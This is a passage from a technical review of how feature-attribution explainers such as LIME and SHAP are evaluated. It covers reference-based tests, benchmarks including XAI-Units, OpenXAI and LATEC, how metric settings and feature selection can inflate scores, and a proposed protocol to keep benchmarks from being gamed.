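*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) distinguishes three sources of reference explanations: human annotations, synthetic data with a planted pattern, and models whose workings can be inspected. Annotations show what people find relevant. A planted pattern shows what a good model ought to use, but a trained model may have found another way to make accurate predictions. Only an inspectable model shows what the model actually does.

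Such models still allow different references. Some benchmarks compare explanations with the coefficients of a linear model, which are the same for every input. Rawal and colleagues object that a local explanation should depend on the input. Carmichael and Scheirer address this by using contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value, so it varies with the input. They also adjust each explainer's scores to the same definition, because LIME returns coefficients on standardised data while SHAP returns contributions relative to a baseline.

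They extend the idea to any model that adds up separate effects:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each $f_j$ is a function of only the features in the set $D_j$, and its value is the true contribution of that set. If $D_j$ contains several features, the effect is an interaction, and an explainer that scores features one at a time has no single score to compare with it. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for all the features involved. They also combine effects that share features.

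The two error measures are Euclidean distance, which reflects both the size and the pattern of the scores, and cosine distance, which ignores their overall size. Both would detect the deletion of small but real effects. In the six-feature example, keeping only the effects of 0.5 and 0.3 increases the cosine distance from 0 to 0.014 and the Euclidean distance from 0 to 0.10. These increases are small given that the ratio rises from 4 to infinity, but they correctly show that the deletion made the explanation less accurate.

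The grouping can hide the deletion of a feature from the explanation. Suppose two features together contribute 0.4, but only through their interaction. A dense explanation might give them 0.2 each, while a sparse one might give 0.4 to one and nothing to the other. Both add up to 0.4, so the test scores them equally, even though the sparse explanation makes one feature look irrelevant.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 synthetic models and on models trained on four real datasets. The error generally grew with the number of features and with the number and order of the interactions. On the real datasets, the average cosine distance ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME and from 0.000 to 0.049 for KernelSHAP. They did not compare different feature selection settings, so their results don't show how much selection increased the error.

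They also found that LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the synthetic models, and that those it did explain tended to be simpler. Its average error therefore seemed to improve as the number of features grew. A selection step could have the same misleading effect if it let an explainer finish on easy inputs and fail on hard ones, unless the evaluator counts the failures.

They also compared each explainer's accuracy as a predictor with the accuracy of its contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across combinations of dataset and model. An explainer can therefore reproduce the model's output well while assigning the wrong contributions to features, which is the main reason to check contributions as well as the surrogate's fit.

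### LIME with and without a LASSO penalty

The closest published equivalent to a selection test comes from *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark modelled on software unit tests, which each check one small piece of behaviour. The researchers set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has a single known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs or letting one feature cancel another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

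They ran LIME on these models with two surrogates, unpenalized linear regression and LASSO. The table shows the mean squared error against the reference attributions, averaged over five trials.

| Behaviour | Handwritten network, linear → LASSO | Trained network, linear → LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 → 0.005 | 0.001 → 0.006 |
| Cancelling features | 0.179 → 0.092 | 0.253 → 0.113 |
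| Interacting features | 0.099 → 0.090 | 0.104 → 0.093 |
| Meaningful zero values | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.247 → 0.230 |
| Logical AND | 0.064 → 0.058 | 0.072 → 0.076 |
| Logical OR | 0.064 → 0.059 | 0.063 → 0.068 |

LASSO made the explanation worse on the weighted sum, where the unpenalised surrogate was already almost exact. It roughly halved the error when features could cancel each other. The improvement was small for interacting features, and the trials varied so much that it may be due to chance.

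This agrees with the view that a penalty helps when there is noise to remove and does harm otherwise. A linear surrogate can't represent cancellation, so its weights may pick up errors that LASSO suppresses. Lee and colleagues attribute the surrogates' difficulty on this task to the model's non-linearity, but they did not investigate why LASSO did better.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because LASSO sets some scores to zero and also shrinks the ones it keeps. If the error is an average over the ten features, shrinking every score by about 0.07 would produce an error of 0.005 on the weighted sum, and so would deleting one score of about 0.22. Refitting after selection would remove most of the shrinkage and show how much of the error remained.

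Lee and colleagues also did not compute a contrast metric for these runs. Computing one would complete the diagnostic, because if the contrast rose on the weighted sum while the error went from 0.000 to 0.005, the contrast would be inflated. The trained networks are less suitable for this because they don't follow the intended behaviour exactly, so some of the apparent error may come from the reference.

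Their results also show how selection can affect a metric that uses no reference explanation. They measured instability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. On a trained network with abrupt changes in its gradients, instability was 55.2 for the unpenalised surrogate and 2.8 for LASSO. On the handwritten version, it was 2.0 for the unpenalised surrogate and 2.8 for LASSO. The large improvement on the trained network doesn't establish that the explanation became more accurate, because an explainer that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

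### When the right answer is itself sparse

A reference with only a few relevant features can make feature selection look better than it is. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They scored each method by the proportion of its attribution that fell on the trigger. On the version of the model that follows the trigger most reliably, LIME scored 0.367 and a method that removes one feature at a time scored 1.000.

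If LIME gives the trigger its largest score, keeping only the top-scoring word would raise LIME's result from 0.367 to 1. The increase would be justified because the other words don't cause the response. But keeping only the top-scoring word would also score 1 on a prompt where ten words mattered, if the metric counted only the strongest. A test with a single trigger therefore can't distinguish an explainer that correctly identifies the model's reliance on one word from one that always returns a single word.

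LIME's original test of recall has a similar weakness, since the black boxes used at most ten words and LIME could select up to ten. A more informative test would vary the number of relevant features while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. If an explainer with $K=10$ does well on models that use ten features and poorly on models that use thirty, its good result is partly due to $K$ matching the number of features in the first test.

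The weighted sum in XAI-Units is useful here because all ten features can contribute. Another XAI-Units model tests for the opposite error by including features that add the same amount to every class and so don't affect the probabilities. On the handwritten version of this model, both LIME surrogates gave those features no credit. Adding up the results of such tests would hide what each test shows, because LASSO can look better or worse overall depending on how many sparse models the benchmark contains.

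A bug in an explainer's software can also look like a flaw in the method. Lee and colleagues found that a popular library applied a normalisation step of the DeepLIFT explainer in the wrong place. Correcting it reduced the error on irrelevant features from 62.9 to zero. Before comparing scores with selection on and off, evaluators should therefore check that both settings return scores with the right sign and on the same scale.

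### Rebuilding the black box from its explanations

Tests on inspectable models don't show whether an explainer will do as well on an ordinary black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a test that needs no reference attributions. The test turns a collection of explanations into a predictor and measures how well that predictor reproduces the black box on held-out data.

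For LIME, they first convert each local weight $\beta_{ij}$ into a contribution by multiplying it by the distance of the feature from its average:

$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)$$

Here $i$ is the training row and $j$ is the feature. They sort the rows by the value of the feature, divide them into 20 groups, and average the contributions in each group. Joining the averages gives a curve $c_j$ that shows how the feature's contribution changes with its value. The predictor adds up the curves:

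$$g(x)=a_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

They fit only the constant $a_0$. This restriction matters because a flexible model trained on the explanations could learn things the explanations don't contain. The final score is the R-squared between $g$ and the black box on new rows, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average output.

On 13 real datasets and four types of black box, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME scored 0.540. Selbæk and Hammer checked these scores against null explanations, which they made by shuffling the values along each curve. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. SHAP's score fell to −0.416 and LIME's to −0.218. The test therefore depends on the content of the explanations, although the size of the fall also depends on how large an explainer's scores are.

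This test would penalise deleting real effects, though only slightly if they are small. In the six-feature example, with independent features of equal variance, keeping only the two largest effects would lower the score from 1 to about 0.97.

Selbæk and Hammer also tried a version that fits one multiplier for each curve. LIME's score rose from 0.540 to 0.762. They attribute this to the ridge penalty in LIME's final regression making the weights too small. SHAP's score rose only from 0.798 to 0.823. Comparing the two versions can therefore help separate a loss of scale from a loss of information.

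Feature selection may also have contributed to LIME's low score. The LIME package keeps ten features by default for tabular data, and eight of the 13 datasets have more than ten columns. Selbæk and Hammer report using the package's defaults except for the handling of continuous features and the number of perturbations. If they kept the ten-feature limit, LIME dropped features on those eight datasets, and rerunning it without the limit would show how much selection affected the score.

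The multipliers could hide that loss. LIME selects features again for every row, so a feature might appear in only half of the explanations. If whether it appears doesn't depend on its value, its average curve will be about half as tall as it should be, and a multiplier of 2 will restore it. The unfitted version would detect the missing contributions, but distinguishing them from ordinary shrinkage would require a run with selection off.

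The test also has limits unrelated to selection. It adds up one curve per feature, so describing interactions can't raise an explanation's score. It averages over a whole collection of explanations, so a few badly inflated ones may have little effect. And an explanation that spreads its information over forty features can score well even if nobody could use it.

Selbæk and Hammer warn against a simpler construction for SHAP, which predicts a new output by averaging the total SHAP scores of nearby rows. Each total equals the black box's output for that row minus its average output, however the explainer divides it among the features. A fabricated explanation with the same total would get the same result. KernelSHAP limited to ten features would too, because its scores must still add up to that total. A prediction test can detect selection only if the individual scores affect the prediction.

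### Testing the metric with explanations made worse on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer also tested other metrics on pairs of explanations whose correct order they knew. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation's curves, or shuffled the curves, and checked how often each metric gave the original a better score than the altered version. The rate expected by chance is 0.5. In the table, moderate noise has half the standard deviation of the curve.

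| Metric | Original beats moderate noise | Original beats shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 |
| Held-out prediction | 0.932 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation measures whether the scores of removed features match the change in the output, and max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Infidelity, which uses the squared error of the predicted changes, usually favoured the shuffled explanation. Sparseness and complexity, which measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features, favoured the damaged explanation in most cases because noise tends to make a few scores much larger than the others.

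Selbæk and Hammer point out that sparseness and complexity are not meant to measure faithfulness. A selection step improves both scores almost by definition, so if a benchmark averages them with faithfulness metrics, deleting features that matter can raise an explainer's overall score.

The experiment degrades curves and then scores predictors built from curves, so it may favour the authors' own metric. It also doesn't include feature deletion. An evaluator could add that by starting from an exact explanation of an additive model and deleting its smallest effects one at a time. For the effects of 0.5, 0.3 and four of 0.05, the results would be:

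| Features kept | Ratio of score totals | Comprehensiveness of the top two | Euclidean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Infinite | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The ratio fails the test because it improves at every step even though the explanation gets worse. Comprehensiveness doesn't change, so deletion can't inflate it here, but comprehensiveness also can't detect the missing effects. Only the comparison with the true contributions ranks the five explanations correctly.

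## What rules can a benchmark set to prevent gaming?

A benchmark can prevent some inflated scores by fixing in advance the metric's settings, the number of features that count as selected, the order of tied features, the number of model queries and the explainer's own settings. Each of these rules has a drawback, usually more computation or a score that covers less of the explanation. Degrading an explanation on purpose shows which metrics give higher scores when features are deleted, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing favourable settings on a real benchmark.

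### Fixing the metric's settings in advance

Many settings of a faithfulness metric have no agreed value. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied metrics that remove pixels in order of importance. The evaluator must choose how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the resulting curve into one score, and whether to normalise the attributions first. Metrics that check whether an explanation falls inside a marked region are harder to manipulate because they usually have one setting or none.

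Wickstrøm and colleagues used four image datasets to compare layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), KernelSHAP and Saliency, which scores each pixel by the gradient of the output. They scored each explainer by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. They allowed three step sizes, three kinds of replacement (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring) and normalisation on or off, which gives 18 combinations of choices that are common in published work.

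Changing only the replacement changed which method ranked first on MNIST. With uniform noise, Saliency ranked first with 20.2 and LRP last with 25.2. With blurring, LRP ranked first with 19.3 and Saliency scored 23.0.

They then searched the combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen explainer over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, any of the three could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
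|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

In the last two rows, Saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only 0.4 points, which may be within the noise for 500 images. LRP's fall from first place to a clear last is more convincing. Rankings on the other datasets were harder to manipulate. On MNIST, the search could put LRP first but not KernelSHAP, and on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever explainer the search favoured.

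Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the settings that gave each explainer its best score. On MNIST, this lowered LRP's score from 25.2 to 7.9 and Saliency's from 20.2 to 6.8. Much of the drop may be an artefact of the step size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time gives a curve with 27 intervals, while removing 56 at a time gives 13. If the software doesn't divide the area under the curve by the number of intervals, doubling the step size cuts the score to $13/27$, or 48%, of its original value, even if the curve keeps its shape.

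The published scores fit this explanation. When the search favoured KernelSHAP on MNIST, all three scores fell to 48% of their starting values and their order didn't change. If the explainers' own best scores also came from the largest step, correcting for step size would reduce the falls from about two thirds to about a third. A benchmark can prevent this form of gaming, with no downside, by scaling the horizontal axis from 0 to 1.

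Fixing the other settings in advance is harder because the right values depend on the data. Replacing pixels with black is reasonable for many photographs, but it may have no effect on an image with a black background. A benchmark therefore needs settings chosen for each dataset, and an unsuitable choice remains until the next version.

LIME with LASSO increases the number of choices because the explainer also has settings. Three selection methods, each with $K$ from one to ten, give 30 versions of LIME. Someone who could also choose among 18 metric settings would have 540 scores to pick from.

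### Averaging over all the acceptable settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose using every acceptable setting instead of picking one. Their Mean Resilience Rank orders the explainers under each setting and averages the ranks:

$$r=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R(a)}{M}$$

$A$ is the set of acceptable settings, $M$ is the number of explainers, and $R(a)$ is an explainer's rank under setting $a$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest. A low score is good here, so a low rank is too. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Three equally good explainers would each average 0.33, so LRP and KernelSHAP are close to chance.

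Averaging an explainer's rank across settings makes it much less useful to search for one favourable setting. With 18 settings, moving from last to first in one of them changes an explainer's average rank by only a ninth of a place. This requires 18 evaluations instead of one, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of acceptable settings could make manipulation worse.

Their own results show how much can depend on that set. Saliency had the best score on FashionMNIST and ImageNet in every printed comparison, both before and after manipulation, yet had the worst average rank on both datasets. This is possible because the printed comparisons cover only a few of the 18 settings. Readers can't tell whether the remaining settings were equally sensible, so a benchmark should publish the scores for each setting as well as the average.

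Average ranks also depend on which other explainers the benchmark includes. Suppose explainer A beats B under three settings and B beats A under two. With 0 as the best rank, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6, so A leads. If the benchmark adds a third explainer, C, which comes last under the first three settings and between B and A under the other two, A's average becomes 0.8 while B's stays at 0.6. B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed.

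This matters for LIME because people can easily submit many variants of it. Someone who entered C as another version of B would push B into first place. A benchmark should therefore rank only one entry per explainer and list the variants separately.

### One feature budget and a rule for ties

Comparing LIME at three features with SHAP at 82 can produce a large lead that has little to do with either method, so a benchmark should score every explainer at the same cut-offs. ERASER used five cut-offs. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues averaged over every possible $k$, which prevents anyone from choosing a favourable number of features but causes problems for sparse explanations.

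The home-equity credit data in OpenXAI have 23 features. If LIME kept ten of them, 12 of the 23 cut-offs would fall among tied features, so the tie-breaking rule would affect more than half of the scores being averaged.

In the additive model with contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the complete ranking has an average signed contrast of 8.3 over all six cut-offs. An explanation that keeps only the first two features can score from 3.7 to 8.3, depending on the order of the other four, with an average of 6.0 over all orders. If the benchmark averages over only the first two cut-offs, both explanations score 4.0, because they agree on the top two features.

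A benchmark can handle tied features in two ways. It can limit the cut-offs to the number of features that every explainer ranks, which removes the ties but ignores anything dense explainers rank correctly below that point. Or it can keep all the cut-offs and average over many random orders of the tied features, which gives the dense explanation credit for its extra information but needs more queries. Reporting both results would show whether a difference comes from the features LIME selected or from those it dropped.

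The published OpenXAI results probably avoid this problem, because LIME seems to have scored nearly all the features. OpenXAI runs the original LIME package, which scores at most ten features by default, and its listed settings don't include the number of features or the selection mode. On the home-equity data, however, LIME's ranking had an average correlation of 0.946 with the ranking by the model's true coefficients. With a limit of ten, 13 of the 23 features would have tied, and even a perfect explanation could not have exceeded about 0.91. Unless the software broke the ties in the right order, LIME ranked more than ten features.

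Ties may have affected a ranking in a larger benchmark, LATEC. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, which ranks 17 explainers on images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent objects), using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. On the medical scans, three faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 explainers in exactly the same order. With a few exceptions, that order matches the order in which the table lists the explainers. For example, LIME, KernelSHAP and three gradient methods are listed consecutively and rank third to seventh.

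Software that ranks tied or undefined scores by position would produce a pattern like this. Klein and colleagues report that rounding attributions to lower precision produced all-zero explanations and undefined scores, and they advise against it. They don't describe this problem in the final rankings, so the pattern could also come from a mistake in preparing the table. Either way, LIME's third place on those three metrics is weak evidence of faithfulness. A benchmark should publish the number of tied and undefined scores alongside its rankings.

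Klein and colleagues also keep only positive attributions, because some of the explainers they compare can't produce negative ones. This lets them compare the explainers on the same terms, but setting the negative attributions to zero makes dense explanations partly sparse. In the six-feature model, the features with contributions of −1 and −2 would tie with any feature that had no effect, so an explainer could no longer score higher for identifying what opposed the prediction.

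LATEC keeps faithfulness separate from complexity, its measure of how concentrated an explanation is. On images, LRP ranked first for low complexity but between 11th and 16th on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP leaves out important features by concentrating on very few. Averaging the two criteria would have let LRP's low complexity compensate for its poor faithfulness results.

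### Equal queries and published selection settings

Hase and colleagues gave every explainer the same number of model queries. LATEC doesn't, and its settings put LIME at a particular disadvantage.

On images, LATEC's LIME divides the input into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fits a LASSO surrogate to ten perturbations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 squares, and with ten perturbations LASSO will normally give at most ten of them a non-zero score, leaving at least 186 tied at zero. Chance also strongly affects which squares it keeps. Even if none of the 196 squares affected the output, the largest correlation between a square and the output over ten perturbations would typically be about 0.8.

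The occlusion explainer in the same benchmark, which covers one region at a time, makes about 64 queries for an image of that size. Expected Gradients, a gradient method that did well in LATEC, uses 40 samples. LIME's poor results on images could therefore reflect its small budget as much as its method. LIME's ranks on the 11 faithfulness metrics were:

| Data | Surrogate | Best rank | Worst rank | Average rank |
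|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | LASSO | 9th of 17 | 17th, on five metrics | 14.7 |
| Medical scans | LASSO | 3rd of 17, on the three metrics with identical ranks | 17th | 8.8 |
| Point clouds | Ridge regression | 1st of 14, on three metrics | 8th, on three metrics | 5.2 |

A benchmark that used one metric could have ranked LIME anywhere from 9th to last on images, or from 1st to 8th on point clouds, depending on the metric. Using all 11 limits the effect of manipulating any one of them. Moving from last to first on a single metric improves a method's average rank over the 11 by about 1.5 places. But a change that exploits one metric may also raise scores on others that use similar procedures. Klein and colleagues found that metrics which insert or delete pixels in small steps usually gave similar rankings.

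LIME had the best average rank of any explainer on point clouds, the only data for which it didn't use LASSO. But LASSO may not have caused the poor results elsewhere, because the black boxes, inputs and removal operator also changed. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower dimensionality of point clouds. A benchmark could settle whether LASSO was responsible by running LIME on the same images with both surrogates and a larger budget.

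The strength of the penalty can matter even more than the choice of surrogate. Captum, a library of explainers for PyTorch models, has its own version of LIME. According to its documentation page, *Lime*, the default surrogate is a LASSO with a penalty of 1.0, fitted to 25 perturbations. The original LIME package doesn't use LASSO by default and usually draws 5,000 perturbations for a text, so "LIME with default settings" can mean very different explainers.

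Captum passes the penalty to scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbations and $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction. Every coefficient is zero if no feature's covariance with the output exceeds $\alpha$ in size. The covariance between an on/off feature and a probability can't exceed 0.25. With $\alpha=1$, the explanation of any predicted probability is therefore zero everywhere.

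In the toy review, "superb" raises the probability by 0.40, so its covariance with the output is about 0.10 if it is present half the time. The explanation would include the word only if the penalty were below 0.10. An evaluator who ranked the features of the all-zero explanation would be scoring only the tie-breaking rule.

The result can differ if the explainer uses a classifier's raw outputs, called logits, which have no upper or lower limit. But a penalty of 1 still removes every feature unless the logit varies by more than 4 across the perturbations. The same penalty could therefore give a confident classifier a detailed explanation for one image and an empty one for another.

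LATEC also lists a penalty of 1 for LIME on images and medical scans. Klein and colleagues chose settings by looking at explanations of five inputs from each dataset, so they would presumably have noticed if all of LIME's were blank. But the same penalty can select different numbers of features for different inputs. To give every input the same budget, a benchmark has to set $K$, as K-LASSO does, or cut each explanation to $K$ features afterwards.

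Benchmarks should publish the settings used to generate explanations, which takes almost no effort. The list should include the library and its version, the selection mode, $K$, any penalty and how the library defines it, the number and type of perturbations, and the output and class being explained. Benchmarks should also report how many features each explanation contains, since an empty explanation may not be obvious from an average score.

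### Separating the metric from the explainer

Measuring a surrogate's fit on fresh perturbations requires extra queries, and it doesn't remove the advantage an explainer gets from altering inputs the same way the metric does.

In LATEC's image tests, occlusion ranked third on a metric that replaces square regions, but 16th on one that flips pixels in much smaller steps. Klein and colleagues attribute the high rank to the first metric's similarity to how occlusion works. OpenXAI has a milder overlap of this kind, because LIME's perturbations and the noise in PGI and PGU both have a standard deviation of 0.1.

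The type of noise in OpenXAI also favours some kinds of explanation. In a logistic regression, adding noise to a feature changes the output in proportion to the feature's coefficient, whatever the feature's value. PGI therefore rewards ranking features by coefficient, which LIME estimates in this case. SHAP instead ranks features by contribution, which also depends on their values, so it could rank the contributions perfectly and still score poorly. On the home-equity data, SHAP had a PGI of 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of random scores, while LIME had 0.076.

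A benchmark can reduce this advantage by including at least one removal operator that none of the explainers uses and reporting results separately for each operator. However, explainers may then disagree legitimately because they measure different things. Adding a small amount of noise to a feature measures how sensitive the output is to it, while replacing the feature with its average measures how much its current value contributes. The benchmark's designers should state which of these they are measuring before they compare explainers.

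Agarwal and colleagues remove another source of luck in OpenXAI by using the position of each test input as the random seed for the metrics, so nobody can rerun the evaluation until the noise happens to suit their explainer. OpenXAI also evaluates every explainer on the same first 1,000 test inputs, or on the whole test set if it has fewer.

### Tuning before the scores are known

A benchmark can let developers tune their explainers on one set of inputs and then score the chosen version on another. Banning tuning altogether would penalise explainers whose default settings suit the data badly. Scoring on separate inputs removes gains that come from luck. If 30 versions of LIME were equally good and their average scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best-scoring version would appear to beat the average by about 0.02. This apparent gain would vanish on new inputs.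 In practice it would usually be smaller than 0.02, because all versions explain the same inputs and so their errors are correlated.

A benchmark should exclude ratios of score totals, because they have a built-in gain that using separate inputs doesn't remove. It should also require the same number of features, $K$, for all inputs in a dataset, so that an explainer can't choose the most favourable $K$ for each one.

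The organisers need a similar restriction, since they choose the metric's settings. Klein and colleagues finished adjusting LATEC's metrics before they analysed any rankings. However, they had adjusted a metric when its scores were too similar to distinguish the explainers. That can fix a metric that isn't working, but it can also exaggerate differences between explainers that are equally good. An organiser who adjusts settings for this reason should check that the new settings don't also separate two copies of the same random explainer.

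### A protocol for admitting LIME with LASSO

The following rules would let a benchmark compare LASSO-based LIME with dense explainers. "Published" means an earlier benchmark or paper used or proposed the rule, and "derived" means the rule follows from the worked examples.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the acceptable metric settings for each dataset, then report all of them and the average rank | Choosing the setting under which a favoured explainer wins | One evaluation per setting | Published by Wickstrøm and colleagues; declaring them publicly in advance is derived |
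| Scale curves to the same width and leave out ratios of score totals | Gains from larger steps or from deleting small scores | Some older results are no longer comparable | Derived |
| Use the same cut-offs for every explainer, and the same $K$ for every input | Choosing a favourable number of features | Some inputs need more features than others | Published; ERASER and OpenXAI share cut-offs, and the LIME paper fixed $K$ within each experiment |
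| Report one average up to the smallest $K$ and another over all cut-offs, with tied features in random order | Credit for an order that the explanation doesn't contain | Extra queries | Derived |
| Give every explainer the same number of model queries | Buying accuracy with more computation | Gradient methods need a conversion rate | Published by Hase and colleagues |
| Measure the surrogate's fit on fresh perturbations, including some from a different sampling scheme | Chance matches, and features that suit only one scheme | Extra queries | Fresh perturbations are published; the second scheme is derived |
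| Publish the selection mode, $K$, penalty, library version and number of non-zero scores | Different explainers under the same name | Very little | Partly published; OpenXAI and LATEC list many settings, and the rest is derived |
| Tune on separate inputs and freeze all settings before scoring | Keeping the luckiest of many versions | Fewer inputs for the final test | Freezing the metrics is published by Klein and colleagues; applying it to $K$ and the selection mode is derived |
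| Run the same surrogate without selection, and a random explainer with the same $K$ | Crediting LASSO for gains that come from sparsity alone | Two more explainers to score | OpenXAI includes a random explainer; matching its $K$ and adding the dense version are derived |
| Count one version of each explainer in the ranking | Changing average ranks by submitting variants | Variants need a separate table | Derived |
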